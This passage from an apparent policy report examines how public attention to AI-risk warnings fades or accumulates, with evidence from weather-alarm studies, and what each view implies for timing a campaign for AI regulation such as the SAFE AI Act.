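Even a bill that Congress supports faces a long wait. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so supporters of a strict law may have to win over many Republicans or wait for a new president in January 2029. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency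 halts almost immediately.

Suppose the September warnings changed opinion, and that the effect halved every 30 days with no further news to renew it. The table shows how much of the effect would remain on each date.

| Event | Days after 8 September 2026 | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Accord signed | 21 | 62% |
| Midterm elections | 56 | 27% |
| Three bills before Congress | 87 | 13% |
| First deadline of the accord | 114 | 7% |
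| Second deadline of the accord | 145 | 4% |
| SAFE AI Act's main measures start, if signed on 1 July 2027 | 846 | Almost none |

If the effect instead levelled off at half its initial size, as the op-eds' effect seemed to, half would remain on every date. The rate of fading therefore matters a great deal for a law that takes a year or more, but hardly at all for an agreement that takes three weeks.

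### Weak laws and lapsed promises

A law that passes during a burst of attention can lose its force afterwards. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed American reforms for years after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation lasted, partly because Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and the airlines reorganised their businesses around competition. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special exemptions, but later Congresses added new ones. This matches the German experience that reforms last when reversing them would be costly. An AI regulator with its own staff and budget would be harder to undo than a promise, though a hostile government could still underfund it.

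Presidential orders are easier to undo than laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that Trump eliminated the Biden administration's AI policies as soon as he returned to office. The safety review that Trump restored 17 months later was also weaker than first planned. PPC Land reports that a draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model, and that the signed order gave it 30 after the industry objected. Hardly any voters can have known about the change, so lobbyists can settle this kind of detail among themselves.

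Voluntary promises have a mixed record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made under the Biden administration. The average company got about half of the available points. The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more than their scores suggest. Because the study covers a single point in time, it can't show whether companies did less as attention faded.

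Deadlines should make the 2026 accord harder to forget, because they give journalists a reason to ask again whether each company has hired its auditor. The last deadline is 31 January. Baird's proposed commission on AI could bring the subject back into the news, but its timing would matter too. The *Deepwater Horizon* commission reported after nine months, and its report did not lead to a safety law. The commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks reported almost three years after the attacks, and Congress reorganised the intelligence services within five months of the report. Terrorism was still a leading issue in 2004, and the victims' families campaigned hard for the commission's proposals.

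### Do repeated alarms tire the public?

The campaigns that follow from the fading and accumulation views could backfire if people stop listening after too many warnings. Nobody appears to have tested this for warnings about AI. The best evidence is about false weather alarms, and it is mixed.

LeClerc and Joslyn tested fatigue directly in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants read a series of forecasts and decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Those who received more false alarms trusted the forecasts less and followed the advice less often. But the effect was modest, and slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference. Giving the probability of freezing along with the advice led to better decisions.

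Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found a more serious effect outside the laboratory. Among American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, those in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false killed more people. A typical difference between areas in the share of false alarms was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) later surveyed people in the south-eastern United States and found no sign that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Neither study randomised the alarms, so other differences between places could have influenced the results.

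People can tell within an hour whether a tornado warning was right, but it may take years to find out whether a warning that AI could cause extinction was, so fatigue is most likely after warnings that give a date. If nothing terrible has happened by 2030, people who remember Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade may take later warnings less seriously. A warning that gives a probability should lose less credibility, as the road experiment suggests, because a year without a disaster does not contradict it.

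There is less reason to think that repetition alone tires people. In the five-wave climate experiment, three messages had a larger effect than one after a week. The second "threat" video in the misinformation experiments did little good but no harm. American concern about extinction fell for more than a year but recovered by April 2026, so the warnings of 2023 did not leave people permanently unwilling to worry. None of this rules out fatigue after dozens of warnings, since the experiments used only a few.

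### What each view would advise

Imagine a campaigner who can pay for twelve articles about AI and expects Congress to vote on a bill in a year.

A campaigner who holds the fading view would save most of the articles for the last two months before the vote, because earlier ones would lose nearly all their effect by then, and attention would fall even faster than belief. The campaigner would also need money for more articles after the law passed, to stop lobbyists from weakening it, and should have answers ready for sceptical columns. The main risk of this plan is that Congress delays the vote.

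On the accumulation view, the campaigner should publish one article a month, starting now. Each should contain a new fact or a memorable case, because repeating the same warning would add little. Progress would be slow, so the campaigner should judge the campaign by asking the same people, six months after they read an article, what they believe about AI and how they rank the issue. A delayed vote would do this plan little harm, but the plan would waste money if the articles had no lasting effect.

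On the timing view, the campaigner should instead spend part of the money on lawyers, who would finish a bill, find supporters in both parties and write provisions that are hard to reverse, such as an independent regulator with secure funding. The campaigner would hold back the articles until an incident, a hearing or a missed deadline drew attention to AI, and then publish them within days. If the president still opposed a strict law then, the campaigner could ask for a smaller step that he might sign, such as making the accord's audits compulsory. This plan depends on an event the campaigner can't control, which might be a disaster that an earlier law would have prevented.
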